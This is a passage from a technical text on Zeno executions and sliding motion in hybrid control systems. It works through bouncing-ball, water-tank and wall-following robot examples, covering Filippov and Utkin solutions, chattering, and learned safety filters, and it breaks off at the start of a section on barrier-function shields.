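To find out what happens after the Zeno time, an engineer has to put back some of the detail the model left out. Johansson, Egerstedt and colleagues (1999) do this in *On the regularization of Zeno hybrid automata* by perturbing the model slightly so that it is no longer Zeno. They follow the perturbed execution past the original Zeno time, then let the perturbation shrink to zero and use the limit as the continuation of the original execution. The perturbation can be a short delay at each switch, a small distance that the state must cover between switches, or a fast continuous motion in place of an instantaneous jump.

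The method works well for the bouncing ball. In *Behavior Based Robotics Using Regularized Hybrid Automata*, Egerstedt, Johansson and colleagues (1999) replace the hard ground with a spring of stiffness 1/*ε*. A ball of mass 1 then stays in contact with the ground for roughly π√*ε* seconds at each bounce, which is 0.31 seconds for *ε* = 0.01 and 0.03 seconds for *ε* = 0.0001. Since no bounce can be shorter than that, only finitely many fit into any finite period. As *ε* shrinks, the motion approaches the original bounces followed by the ball lying still, as expected.

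For the tanks, the answer depends on the perturbation. Suppose first that the hose takes *ε* seconds to move and keeps filling the old tank while it moves. After 2 seconds both tanks are at their limits, so the controller starts a new move as soon as the last one ends, and the hose spends equal time at each tank. Each tank then receives 2 litres a second on average. Tank 1 loses 2 litres a second, so it stays at 1 litre. Tank 2 loses 3 litres a second, so it is empty at 3 seconds.

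Now suppose the hose moves instantly, but only after the tank without it has lost another *ε* litres. Tank 2 loses that much in *ε*/3 seconds and tank 1 in *ε*/2 seconds, so the hose spends two-fifths of the time at tank 1 and three-fifths at tank 2. Tank 1 then loses 0.4 litres a second and tank 2 loses 0.6, so tank 2 is empty at about 3.7 seconds. Neither result depends on the size of *ε*, so the two results still differ however small *ε* is.

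Sensor noise is another possible perturbation. In *The probabilistic convolution regularization of Zeno hybrid systems*, Belgacem, Bensalah and colleagues replace the sharp switch with an average of the two flows, weighted by the probability that a noisy sensor puts the level on either side of the limit. As the noise shrinks, they again get an equal split of the inflow, but only while both tanks are below their limits. In one of their simulations, the tanks lose 1.5 and 3.5 litres a second. Half the inflow is more than tank 1 loses and would raise it back above its limit, so the controller holds tank 1 at 1 litre while tank 2 drains at 1 litre a second.

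*On the Relaxation of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2017) avoids the ambiguity by constructing a single trajectory that continues past the Zeno time for each starting state and input, and it gives numerical approximations that provably converge to that trajectory. This is convenient for simulation, but the trajectory is unique because the construction fixes how the switch behaves, and a real hose may behave differently.

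In all these continuations, the total volume falls by 1 litre a second, so at least one tank is below its limit immediately after 2 seconds. A designer can rely on that conclusion without knowing how the valve works, but which tank runs dry, and when, depends on the valve. Johansson, Lygeros and colleagues (2000) also note in *Hybrid Automata* that one or both tanks will drain, and that the course of events depends on the dynamics of the switch, which the model treats as instantaneous.

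### A robot with two behaviors

Egerstedt and colleagues tried regularization on a mobile robot, the Nomad 200, which senses obstacles with a ring of 16 ultrasonic sensors. One behavior steered the robot toward a goal, and the other steered it away from any obstacle closer than a set safety distance. They modeled each behavior as a separate mode and assumed that the robot drove at constant speed and could change its heading instantly.

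When an obstacle lay between the robot and the goal, this model could be Zeno in the same way as the robot at the wall. Goal attraction pushed the robot into the safety zone, and obstacle avoidance pushed it straight back out. The researchers added a third mode that moves the robot along the edge of the zone. Following Filippov's method, the velocity in this mode is a weighted average of the velocities in the other two, with the weight chosen to keep the robot on the edge. A program can calculate the weight from those two velocities, so nobody has to design the third mode by hand.

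They compared three designs on the robot's simulator so that each run could start from identical conditions. When both behaviors were active and their commands were blended, the robot went round the obstacle in a smooth curve. With hard switching between two modes, it chattered. Adding a third mode made the path satisfactory, even though only one mode was active at a time. They report that the same code also ran satisfactorily on the real robot.

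The evidence is thin by current standards, since the comparison uses only plots of the robot's path and doesn't report clearance or the number of switches. But it supports the diagnosis, because the Zeno execution in the model corresponded to visible chattering in the more realistic simulator, and removing the Zeno execution also removed the chattering. However, the supervisor now has a third controller, which drives the robot along the edge of the safety zone, and a safety proof has to cover that controller as well.

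### Completing the model

In *Beyond Zeno*, Zheng, Lee and Ames (2006) object to regularization because a minimum time between switches gives up the assumption that switches are instantaneous, which was the reason for using a hybrid model. It can also slow a simulation, because the model again combines very fast and very slow motion, and it can produce several futures for a physical system that normally has only one.

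They prefer to treat a Zeno model as unfinished and to add the missing modes directly. Their procedure has four steps:

- List every cycle of modes that uses no transition twice.
- For each cycle, find the states that can trigger its first switch and that still satisfy the trigger after the whole cycle of switches. If there are any, the cycle may be Zeno.
- Add a new mode that takes over in exactly those states, and remove them from the old trigger.
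- Specify how the system moves in the new mode.

For the ball, the only such state is zero height with zero speed, and the ball stays there in the new mode. For the tanks, the new mode takes over when both levels are at or below their limits. Zheng and colleagues then give each tank half the inflow, but they note that someone else might give three-quarters to tank 1, and they say they cannot determine which is better. With the flow rates used here, the three-quarters split would make tank 1 gain 1 litre a second and empty tank 2 in half a second.

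The first three steps are routine. The fourth generally needs someone who knows the machine, except in special cases such as mechanical systems with impacts, where the laws of motion determine the answer. The method therefore leaves the designer with the same choice as regularization, but makes it explicit.

Dashkovskiy and Feketa continue the execution without adding a mode. They restart the system from its limit point and track the number of Zeno times so far, along with the elapsed time and the number of jumps. The second ball can then finish its bounces, and they can analyze stability over the whole motion. The tanks have two continuations because they have two limit points, with the same water levels but the hose at different tanks. A restart may not help if the limit point itself triggers a switch, as it does under the rule "switch at 1 litre or less". The restarted system then has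 to switch at once, and it may go on switching without any time passing.

### What simulators do

A simulator needs some computing time for each switch, so it cannot work through infinitely many. According to *Enclosing the Behavior of a Hybrid System*, the simulator usually either ignores some of the events or risks looping forever.

In MathWorks' *Simulation of Bouncing Ball*, a tutorial for the simulator Simulink, a run with the basic event-detection method stops when it exceeds the default limit of 1,000 consecutive events. With an adaptive method, the run continues past the Zeno time, at about 20 seconds, but it issues a warning and the ball's computed state chatters heavily from then on. A second version of the model uses a special block that handles position and velocity together and can detect when they have become inconsistent. In this version, the ball settles at exactly zero.

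Smaller time steps do not solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues explain that as the step *h* shrinks, a simulation's truncation error falls as *h*<sup>n</sup> for a method of order *n*, but its accumulated round-off error grows as *η*/*h*, where *η* is the round-off in a single operation. The total error is smallest when *h* is around *η*<sup>1/(n+1)</sup>. For a fourth-order method with a round-off of 10<sup>−16</sup>, that is about 0.0006 seconds. From the thirteenth flight onward, the ball that takes off at 10 metres per second is in the air for less time than that. The simulation by Zheng and colleagues therefore switches to the post-Zeno mode slightly early, once the state is within the numerical tolerance of the limit or would reach it in less than one minimum step.

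A plot that ends at the Zeno time is dangerous because it looks like a success. The tank simulation, for example, stops with both levels at 1 litre. *Enclosing the Behavior of a Hybrid System* proposes a better output, a region guaranteed to contain the state throughout a time interval, however many events occur in it. For certain types of Zeno behavior, these regions remain valid up to and beyond the Zeno time.

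### When a Zeno execution is the best one

So far the Zeno execution has looked like a defect, but excluding it can also exclude the best solution to a control problem.

*Optimality of Zeno Executions in Hybrid Systems* (Clark and Oprea, 2022) studies a bouncing ball that a controller can push up or down. The ball must be at height 1 with zero speed after 10 seconds. The mass and gravity are both 1, the ball keeps 0.5625 of its speed at each bounce, and the cost is half the integral of the squared force. One plan is to do nothing until the ball has bounced infinitely often and come to rest, and then lift it. Lifting it over the last *T* seconds costs *T*/2 + 6/*T*³. The lowest cost is 1.63, at *T* = √6, or about 2.45 seconds.

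The plan works only if the ball comes to rest in time. A ball released from a height of 0.1 stops after about 1.6 seconds. (The formula printed in the paper gives 3.1, apparently by mistake, but either is early enough.) Clark and Oprea compared the plan with the best finite-bounce trajectories they could find numerically. Waiting was best when the ball started low and slow. From other starting states, pushing the ball through three, four or five bounces was better.

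The standard tool for such problems, the hybrid maximum principle, cannot find the waiting plan because its equations break down at the Zeno time. *Symplectic Geometry in Hybrid and Impulsive Optimal Control* (2025) proves that Zeno trajectories almost never occur under its conditions (they form a set of measure zero). The optimum can still be one of them, as the ball example shows. *Dynamics and Optimal Control of State-Triggered Affine Hybrid Systems* (Clark, 2024) extends this result to a class of systems in which a Zeno strategy beats every non-Zeno one if the time horizon is long enough.

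These examples do not justify the tank controller's Zeno execution. The ball's Zeno execution is a legitimate idealization because everyone agrees that the ball is at rest afterward, and the cost calculation depends on that continuation. When the infinitely many switches are the controller's own, as in Fuller's problem, a designer can usually avoid them with little loss of performance. *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation controls* (Caponigro, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2013) adds a small penalty *ε* for each switch. Under suitable controllability conditions, the best plan then switches only finitely often, and its cost without the penalty approaches the true optimum as *ε* goes to zero.

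### Before trusting a proof

A safety proof for a switched model also needs a proof that every execution lasts for unlimited time, measured in seconds rather than jumps. A minimum time between switches is enough to guarantee this. According to *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (2026), many papers assume that Zeno behavior does not occur, so a designer should check for that assumption among the theorem's conditions. The assumption is harmless if the supervisor's code enforces it, for example with a timer, but the model should then include the timer because it changes how the machine moves.

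If the model is Zeno, the designer should add the actual machine's delays and sensor errors and prove the claim again using their real values, not values that shrink to zero. In the wall example, suppose the supervisor reads the distance every *T* seconds, with exact readings and an immediate response. The task policy has control only after a reading above 1 metre, and it can bring the robot at most *T* metres closer before the next reading. The robot therefore stays more than 1 − *T* metres from the wall for as long as it runs.

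## What happens when both policies push toward the switching surface?

As the supervisor reads the distance to the wall more often, the robot's path approaches the line *d* = 1. An engineer can calculate the motion along that line from the two policies without simulating any switches, and the same calculation predicts where the robot will get stuck.

### Why no ordinary solution exists

An ordinary solution of a differential equation is a smooth path whose velocity always matches what the equation gives for the current state. If such a path starts at *d* = 1, the supervisor picks the fallback, so the distance must grow at 2 metres per second. But an instant later the robot is above the line, where the task policy gives a velocity of −1. A smooth path's velocity cannot jump from 2 to −1, so no ordinary solution starts from the line.

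Cortés (2009), in *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, gives this argument for a point that moves toward zero at speed 1 from either side. He also shows that the failure depends on the velocity the equation assigns at exactly zero. If that velocity were zero, staying there would be an ordinary solution. No sensor can pick out one exact point, so a useful definition of a solution should not depend on the velocity there.

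A weaker definition, the Carathéodory solution, allows the path to violate the equation at a set of times whose total length is zero. This covers a path that crosses a surface, because the violation lasts only an instant, but not a robot that slides along *d* = 1, because its velocity differs the whole time from the one either policy commands.

Yet such motion does occur. Cortés describes a brick that slides down a rough ramp, stops and stays put. The usual friction formula gives a force that opposes the motion and is zero at zero speed, so under it gravity should set the stopped brick moving again.

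### Filippov's weighted average

The mathematician A. F. Filippov solved the problem by ignoring the velocity on the surface and using only the velocities near it. Near any point of the line *d* = 1 there are two, **f**<sub>task</sub> = (−1, 1) and **f**<sub>fallback</sub> = (2, 0). On the line, Filippov allows any weighted average

*α* **f**<sub>task</sub> + (1 − *α*) **f**<sub>fallback</sub>, with *α* between 0 and 1.

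A Filippov solution is a path whose velocity is one of the allowed ones at almost every moment. The path must be absolutely continuous, meaning that it equals its starting point plus the integral of its velocity. Away from the surface, only one velocity is allowed at each point, so Filippov solutions are the same as ordinary solutions there.

*A Piecewise Smooth Control-Lyapunov Function Framework for Switching Stabilization* (2015) notes that if each controller gives a continuous velocity, any measurable switching rule has a Filippov solution, and practically every rule an engineer could program is measurable. The run at the wall can therefore continue past 2 seconds.

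To find the weight, let *s* be a function of the state that is zero on the surface and positive on the task policy's side. For the robot, *s* = *d* − 1. Let *a* be the rate of change of *s* under the task policy and *b* its rate under the fallback. The state stays on the surface only if *s* does not change, so

*αa* + (1 − *α*)*b* = 0, which gives *α* = *b*/(*b* − *a*).

At the wall, *a* = −1 and *b* = 2, so the weight on the task policy is 2/3. The robot's velocity is 2/3 × (−1, 1) + 1/3 × (2, 0) = (0, 2/3). It slides along the wall at 2/3 of a metre per second, which is also its average speed along the wall when readings come every 0.01 seconds or every second.

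The values agree because the weight is also the share of time the task policy must be in control for the distance to stay steady, whatever causes the switches.

The weight adjusts to disturbances. Engineers use this effect in sliding mode control, which deliberately switches a command to hold a system on a chosen surface. Suppose a steady wind, which the supervisor does not measure, pushes the robot toward the wall at *w* metres per second. Then *a* = −1 − *w* and *b* = 2 − *w*, so *α* = (2 − *w*)/3. At *w* = 0.5 the robot still holds its distance of 1 metre, but it moves along the wall at only 0.5 metres per second. Once *w* exceeds 2, the fallback can no longer push the robot back, and the wind carries it into the wall.

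### Crossing, sliding and repelling surfaces

The signs of *a* and *b* determine what happens at the surface.

| Rate under task policy (*a*) | Rate under fallback (*b*) | Type of surface | Motion from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | positive | sliding | along the line |
| negative | negative | crossing | toward the wall |
| positive | positive | crossing | away from the wall |
| positive | negative | repelling | to either side, or along the line |

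A surface can change type along its length. If the task policy gradually turns away from the wall, *a* rises toward zero and *α* rises toward 1. When *a* reaches zero, the sliding velocity equals the task policy's velocity, so the robot leaves the line without a jump in velocity.

A programming mistake could create a repelling surface. If the comparison in the code is reversed, the fallback acts above the line and the task policy below it. A robot that starts exactly on the line can then move away from the wall, move toward it, or slide along the line, because the formula still gives a weight of 2/3. A weight between 0 and 1 therefore does not prove that a real robot will slide, and the signs need checking too. A one-dimensional example of this kind has infinitely many solutions from the same starting point, because the point can stay put for any length of time before it moves left or right.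 Cortés lists three of them: moving left, moving right and staying put.

A working fallback rules out this ambiguity. Cortés states a theorem for two regions separated by a smooth surface, with smooth velocities on each side. If at least one of the two velocities points into the other region at every point of the surface, each starting state has exactly one Filippov solution. A fallback that pushes away from the wall everywhere on the line meets this condition whatever the task policy does there.

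Many neural networks are not smooth enough for that theorem, because their outputs have kinks. *Discontinuous integro-differential equations and sliding mode control* (Polyakov, 2025) gives a version for surfaces that both sides push toward. This version needs only a one-sided Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast nearby paths can separate. Networks built from piecewise-linear units satisfy this condition.

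Inertia can turn a sliding surface into a crossing one. Suppose the policies set the robot's acceleration and the supervisor switches based only on distance *d*. When the robot reaches the line at speed *v*, *d*′ = −*v* under either policy because its speed cannot change instantly, so it crosses the line and turns back only later. Egerstedt and colleagues' analysis predicted sliding, but they saw chattering in the Nomad simulator. They give a related explanation, that the analysis had left out the robot's dynamics.

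Sliding becomes possible again if the switching surface also depends on speed. Let *x* be the distance to a stopping line and *v* the speed toward it. A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared can stop in time if *x* is at least *v*²/2, so let *s* = *x* − *v*²/2. Suppose the task policy accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and the fallback brakes at 2. Then *a* = −2*v*, *b* = *v* and *α* = 1/3. The average acceleration is 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1, so the robot slows down at exactly the rate used to define the surface.

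### Safe and permanently stuck

Suppose the task policy instead drives the robot straight toward a goal behind the wall, with *d*′ = −1 and *y*′ = 0. The rates *a* and *b* are the same as before, so the weight is still 2/3. The velocity is now 2/3 × (−1, 0) + 1/3 × (2, 0) = (0, 0), and the robot stays where it is forever.

The robot stops even though neither policy has a resting point there, because the two velocities point in exactly opposite directions and the average that keeps it on the line is zero. With readings every 0.01 seconds, it chatters across the same two centimetres as before, and a safety monitor would detect nothing wrong. Reading the sensor more often does not help, because each policy still runs for the same share of the time.

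The robot does not have to start directly opposite the goal to get stuck. Put the goal 1 metre behind the wall at *y* = 0, and let the task policy head for it at 1 metre per second from wherever the robot is. From a point on the line *d* = 1, the goal is *r* = √(4 + *y*²) metres away. Then *a* = −2/*r*, and with *b* = 2 the weight is *r*/(*r* + 1). The sliding speed is

*y*′ = −*y*/(*r* + 1).

This always points toward *y* = 0. A robot 3 metres to one side slides back at about 0.65 metres per second and slows as it gets closer. Every run along this wall ends at the point opposite the goal.

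The robot is less likely to get stuck at a round obstacle. In the design by Egerstedt and colleagues, obstacle avoidance pushes at right angles to the edge of the safety zone, so only goal attraction moves the robot along the edge. On a circular zone with the goal on the far side, this attraction moves the robot away from the point on the edge directly opposite the goal. The robot gets stuck only if it arrives exactly at that point, and any small disturbance then frees it.

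Smoothing the controller cannot remove the problem completely. Murillo-González and Poveda explain in *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* that an obstacle creates a topological obstruction, so no smooth feedback law can both bring a robot to its target from everywhere and robustly avoid the obstacle. Roughly, the robot passes the obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, and under a smooth law there must be points in between from which it passes on neither side. Their controller instead switches between two feedback laws, with hysteresis.

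A better fallback also helps. *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control (Extended version)* (Sawant, Polushin and Tayebi, 2024) describes a controller that switches between moving toward the target and avoiding obstacles, based on how close the obstacles are and whether the straight path to the target is clear. It guarantees that the robot reaches the target safely from any starting point, provided that the obstacles are convex and the gaps between them are wider than the robot. The fallback at the wall, by contrast, can only back away, and the supervisor returns control as soon as it has, even though the wall is still in the way.

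### Averaging commands instead of velocities

Vadim Utkin, one of the founders of sliding mode control, calculates the sliding motion in another way. His *equivalent control* is the steady command that would keep the state on the surface. If the system moves according to *x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*), where *u* is the command, the engineer solves

∇*s* · *f*(*x*, *u*<sub>eq</sub>) = 0

for *u*<sub>eq</sub> and then puts *u*<sub>eq</sub> back into *f* to get the motion. The symbol ∇*s* is the gradient of *s*, so the equation says that *s* stays constant.

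Polyakov illustrates the idea with the system *x*′ = *u* + 0.5 sin(3*t*) and the switching command *u* = −sign(*x*), which always pushes toward zero with strength 1. The state reaches zero and stays there. The equivalent control is then −0.5 sin(3*t*), which exactly cancels the disturbance even though the controller does not measure it.

Filippov's and Utkin's methods give the same motion if the command enters the dynamics linearly and all parts of the command share one weight. For the robot at the wall, the command is the velocity, so averaging the commands is the same as averaging the velocities. A supervisor that switches the whole command at once has only one weight. If the two parts of the command could have separate weights, the speed away from the wall would have to be 0, but the speed along the wall could be anything from 0 to 1. Polyakov cites a 1960 example by Neimark in which shared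 and separate weights lead to different sets of solutions.

The methods give different results when the robot's velocity depends nonlinearly on the command. Suppose the robot drives at a constant 1 metre per second and the policies choose only its heading. The task policy steers 60 degrees toward the wall and the fallback 60 degrees away from it. Their velocities are (−0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, 0.5). With equal weights, the average velocity is (0, 0.5), so a robot that zigzags between the two headings advances along the wall at half a metre per second. The average heading is parallel to the wall, and a robot that holds this heading advances at 1 metre per second.

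In other systems the two answers even differ in direction. Bonet, Seara and colleagues (2016), in *A unified approach to explain contrary effects of hysteresis and smoothing*, analyze an example that Filippov and Utkin themselves proposed:

Both policies push toward the switching surface in the system *x*′ = 0.3 + *u*³, *y*′ = −0.5 − *u*, where *u* = 1 above the line *y* = 0 and *u* = −1 below it.

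The velocities are (1.3, −1.5) above the line and (−0.7, 0.5) below it. Filippov's method gives the upper velocity a weight of 0.25, so *x*′ = 0.25 × 1.3 − 0.75 × 0.7 = −0.2. Utkin's condition *y*′ = 0 gives *u* = −0.5, so *x*′ = 0.3 − 0.125 = 0.175. If a hazard is 1 metre to the right, the state moves away from it by Filippov's method but reaches it in less than 6 seconds by Utkin's.

Bonet and colleagues prove that each answer is right for a different kind of controller. If the command jumps between its two values, with a small hysteresis band, the motion stays close to Filippov's. If the command changes smoothly between them across a thin layer, as in some shields that blend their policies, the motion stays close to Utkin's. They report that Utkin advised using equivalent control only when the command enters linearly.

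Smoothing a model therefore cannot determine which method applies. *Smoothing tautologies, hidden dynamics, and sigmoid asymptotics for piecewise smooth systems* (2015) explains that smoothing preserves whatever combination the modeler has already assumed at the surface. For example, smoothing the weight in Filippov's average gives Filippov's motion again.

For a supervisor that picks one policy at a time, Filippov's average is the natural choice as long as the actuators can follow the switching. Bonet and colleagues also study a command that takes a short time to change. If this time is short enough compared with the width of the hysteresis band, the motion is still close to Filippov's. If the steering is much slower than the switching, the wheels never reach either policy's angle and stay near the average heading. The robot then moves along the wall at closer to 1 metre per second than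 to 0.5.

### Where two surfaces meet

The weight formula has one unknown and one condition, but with several constraints there can be more unknowns than conditions. *Extended Hybrid Model Reference Adaptive Control of Piecewise Affine Systems* (2015) notes that the equations for the weights are then generally underdetermined, so there is no unique sliding velocity.

For example, a drone flying along the edge between a wall and a ceiling might have to keep 1 metre from both. Its supervisor checks each distance separately. The rates below are in metres per second.

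| Policy in control | Distance to wall | Distance to ceiling | Progress along the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| task policy | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| wall fallback | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| ceiling fallback | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| both fallbacks | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both distances stay at 1 metre only if the task policy and the "both fallbacks" mode have equal weights and the two single fallbacks also have equal weights. The four weights must add up to 1, so the task policy's weight can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the drone's speed along the edge can be anything from 0 to half a metre per second.

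Under real switching, the drone moves at one of these speeds, and small details determine which. Suppose the supervisor reads both distances every 0.01 seconds. If the drone starts exactly 1.00 metres from both surfaces, both fallbacks act and move it to 1.01 metres from each. The task policy then brings it back, and the drone advances at half a metre per second on average. If the drone starts one centimetre farther from the ceiling, at 1.01 metres, but still 1.00 metres from the wall, the two fallbacks alternate, starting with the wall fallback. The task policy never gets control, so the drone makes no progress.

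Both drones in the example are safe, but a simulated run cannot establish safety where solutions are not unique. Cortés calls a property *weak* if at least one solution from each starting state has it and *strong* if all of them do. A safety claim has to be strong, and a simulated run produces only one of the possible solutions.

Some points where several regions meet are harmless. Cortés describes a robot in a square room that always moves directly away from the nearest wall. On a diagonal, two walls are equally near, and the robot slides along the diagonal to the center. Four regions meet at the center, but the only solution that starts there stays there.

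### How closely fast switching follows the slide

For a hysteresis band that extends a distance *h* on either side of the surface, Bonet and colleagues prove that the position along the surface differs from Filippov's by at most *Lh* over a fixed period, where *L* does not depend on *h*. Each cycle of switches adds an error of order *h*², and the number of cycles grows like 1/*h*, so the total error is of order *h*.

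At the wall, the error does not accumulate because the velocities are constant. With a band from 1 − *h* to 1 + *h*, the task policy has control for 2*h* seconds and the fallback for *h* seconds in each cycle. The robot is never more than 2*h*/3 metres ahead of or behind the ideal slide, or about 7 millimetres for *h* = 1 centimetre.

The theorem requires both policies to push toward the surface everywhere along the stretch, and their velocities to vary smoothly. The constant can be large if a policy's output changes sharply over short distances, as may happen with a neural network. It can also grow with the length of the period, so a good match over ten seconds does not guarantee a good match over an hour.

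The distance from the surface matters more for safety than the position along it. According to *Higher Order Sliding Modes* (2002), the largest distance is proportional to the time between measurements or to the switching delay. The earlier bound of *T* metres for the robot at the wall is an example of this relationship.

### Testing whether the slide is safe

No Filippov solution leaves the safe set *d* ≥ 1, because it would have to move into *d* < 1, where the only allowed velocity is 2 metres per second away from the wall. The robot still fails the obvious safety test, which requires every velocity allowed on the set's boundary to point inward or along the boundary. On the line *d* = 1, Filippov's definition allows every value of *d*′ from −1 to 2, including the task policy's −1, which points out of the set.

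A simple remedy is to put the switching surface inside the safe set, not on its boundary. If the robot must stay at least 0.9 metres from the wall and the supervisor still switches at 1 metre, only the fallback acts near the boundary. The test now passes with *d*′ = 2, for every Filippov solution and any task policy. The extra 10 centimetres also leave room for a real supervisor's overshoot.

A sliding robot can still run into a hazard that the safety margin doesn't cover. Suppose there is a staircase at *y* = 10, and the robot starts 3 metres from the wall at *y* = 0. The task policy alone would drive it into the wall at *y* = 3, and the fallback alone would never move it along the wall. With the supervisor, the robot reaches the line after 2 seconds at *y* = 2, then slides the remaining 8 metres to the stairs in 12 seconds. Testing each policy separately from that starting point would never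 have brought the robot to the stairs.

An engineer therefore has to check the sliding velocity against every hazard near the surface. For a hazard with barrier function *B*, the rate of change of *B* during the slide is the weighted average of its rates under the two policies. If neither policy reduces *B* at the edge of the hazard, the slide does not reduce it either. At the stairs, *B* = 10 − *y* falls at 1 metre per second under the task policy and stays constant under the fallback, so it falls at 2/3 of a metre per second during the slide. To avoid the stairs, the robot needs both a safety margin that includes them and a fallback that backs up along the wall, because the existing fallback does not move it away from them.

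## Why do real supervisors chatter?

In the ideal model, the robot slides along a line exactly 1 metre from the wall. *Sliding Mode Control* (Usai, 2016) points out that physical devices cannot switch infinitely fast, so a real robot can only approximate this path. The supervisor works with old and slightly wrong readings, and the motors respond late. Each of these imperfections lets the robot overshoot the line before the correction takes effect.

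### One threshold, read every 0.05 seconds

Suppose the supervisor reads the distance every 0.05 seconds and its choice takes effect at once. Between readings, the task policy brings the robot 5 centimetres closer to the wall, or the fallback takes it 10 centimetres farther away. As with readings every 0.01 seconds, a cycle lasts three periods and contains two switches, so the policy now changes about 13 times a second. The distance swings between 1.00 and 1.10 m if a reading falls at exactly 1.00 m, and between about 0.95 and 1.05 m if a reading falls just above it. In all cases, it stays between 0.95 and 1.10 m.

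Now suppose each choice takes effect 0.1 seconds late. The supervisor reads 1.00 m and selects the fallback, but the robot reaches 0.90 m before the fallback acts. The supervisor selects the fallback again at the next three readings, which are 0.95 m, 0.90 m and, on the way back, 1.00 m. The fallback therefore acts for four periods and takes the robot to 1.30 m. The task policy then needs eight periods to bring it back to 0.90 m. If the readings are timed less favorably, the robot gets as close as 0.85 m.

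With the delay, the swing is four times as large, at 40 centimetres, but the policy changes only 3.3 times a second. A low switching rate therefore does not mean that a supervisor is working well.

Computation may contribute little to the delay. The supervisor that Jäger and colleagues tested took at most 4.13 ms, and this robot would move 4 millimetres toward the wall in that time. Sensors, communication and motors can take much longer.

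Sensor errors and disturbances widen the range further. Let *T* be the time between readings, *τ* the delay, *e* the largest reading error and *w* the speed of the strongest gust, which may blow toward the wall or away from it. The distance then stays between

1 − *e* − (1 + *w*)(*T* + *τ*) and 1 + *e* + (2 + *w*)(*T* + *τ*).

| Imperfections | Closest to the wall (m) | Farthest from the wall (m) |
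|---|---|---|
| readings every 0.05 s | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| and a delay of 0.1 s | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| and reading errors of up to 3 cm | 0.82 | 1.33 |
| and gusts of up to 0.5 m/s | 0.745 | 1.405 |

As in the earlier example with 30-centimetre errors, noise can also add switches near the line.

### Slow wheels and slow sensors

A supervisor that reads the distance continuously and decides instantly can still chatter. Suppose the wheels approach each commanded velocity gradually, closing about 63% of the remaining difference in velocity every 0.1 seconds. When the fallback takes over from the task policy at full speed, the robot travels another 1.9 centimetres toward the wall before it turns round. With this lag alone, the back-and-forth swings slowly die away, but they continue indefinitely if the distance sensor has a similar lag.

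*Chattering Suppression Methods in Sliding Mode Control Systems* (Lee and Utkin, 2007) traces chattering to actuator and sensor dynamics left out of the model. One of its tools is the describing function method, which replaces the on-off command with its main sine wave. An oscillation can sustain itself at the frequency where the system delays this wave by half a cycle, because each correction then reinforces the swing it should oppose.

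For the robot, the step from velocity to distance always delays the wave by a quarter of a cycle. At 10 radians per second, each of the two lags adds an eighth of a cycle, for a total delay of half a cycle. This frequency corresponds to 3.2 switches a second. An exact calculation gives about 3.0, with the robot swinging by 27 centimetres.

Boiko notes that high-frequency vibrations can occur in sliding mode systems even when a continuous command replaces the switch.

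### How much chattering is too much?

Every real machine vibrates a little, so a definition has to separate harmless vibration from the dangerous kind. Levant (2010), in *Chattering Analysis*, imagines that the system moves against friction of constant strength and measures the heat that its departures from the ideal path would release. For the robot beside the wall, this is the total distance it travels toward the wall and away from it. The task policy moves it at 1 metre per second for two-thirds of the time and the fallback at 2 metres per second for the rest, so the total is

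2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 metres every second.

This figure does not depend on *T*. Reading the sensor more often makes the swings smaller but more frequent, so the robot travels just as far back and forth.

Levant classifies chattering by what happens to this quantity as the imperfections shrink to zero. Chattering is infinitesimal if the quantity goes to zero, bounded if it stays finite but doesn't go to zero, and unbounded if it grows without limit. He considers the last two potentially destructive and proves that the chattering in standard sliding mode control is bounded. A continuous controller with a fixed gain has only infinitesimal chattering. But if the designer keeps raising the gain to make the controller react more sharply, even vanishingly small noise can make the chattering unbounded.

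The total variation of the command is the sum of the sizes of all its changes. Each switch at the wall changes the commanded speed away from the wall by 3 metres per second, so at 13 switches a second the total variation grows by about 40 metres per second every second. Halving *T* doubles that rate. The 0.1-second delay lowers the rate to 10, but the robot comes closer to the wall. Total variation therefore measures how hard a supervisor works the motors, not how safe it is, so safety needs a separate measure.

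### When the safety margin is learned

So far the supervisor has compared a true distance, or a noisy reading of it, with a threshold. Many recent shields instead use a neural network to estimate how safe a state or a proposed command is. Unlike sensor noise, the network's errors depend on the state, so they change the shape of the switching surface.

Suppose the true margin is *d* − 1 and the network's estimate is wrong by at most 4 centimetres, in a ripple that repeats every 4 centimetres of distance:

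estimate = *d* − 1 + 0.04 sin(2π(*d* − 1)/0.04).

The true margin crosses zero only at 1 metre, but the estimate crosses zero five times, at about 0.966, 0.976, 1.000, 1.024 and 1.034 m. The first, third and fifth crossings are sliding lines, because the task policy acts just outside each one and the fallback just inside. The other two are repelling. In the ideal model, a robot that arrives from far away slides along the outermost line. A disturbance of just over a centimetre inward moves it to the line at 1.000 m, and another of about 2.5 centimetres moves it to the one at 0.966 m. With readings every 0.05 seconds, each step is longer than the whole ripple, so which policy acts next depends on exactly where the robot lands.

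*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses this kind of error, which occurs on both familiar and unfamiliar states because the network generalizes imperfectly. After each step, the method uses the new observation to compute the value the network should have predicted, and it accounts for the resulting errors when it switches.

The training data can also make the estimate too steep. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) studies shields that work from camera images and learn their constraints from a classifier that labels situations safe or unsafe. It proves that, under mild conditions, the bound on the steepness of the safety value grows in proportion to the steepness of the margin used to train it. A classifier's output jumps from one extreme to the other, so the shield cannot distinguish safer commands from riskier ones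 until the last moment. If the estimate at the wall rose from −1 to 1 within 2 centimetres, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 would add only 5 millimetres of clearance.

The fallback in such shields is usually the command with the highest estimated safety, which may be very different from what the task policy proposed. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out that this command is chosen without regard to the task, and reports jitter when the shield switches to it. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes the same problem, sudden and unwanted interventions, in a shield for a robot hand. Both papers replace the hard switch with a smaller correction.

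### Barrier-function shields on a computer

A barrier-function shield makes such a correction by calculation. At each step it picks the command closest to the task policy's that satisfies

*b*′ ≥ −*γ*(*b*),

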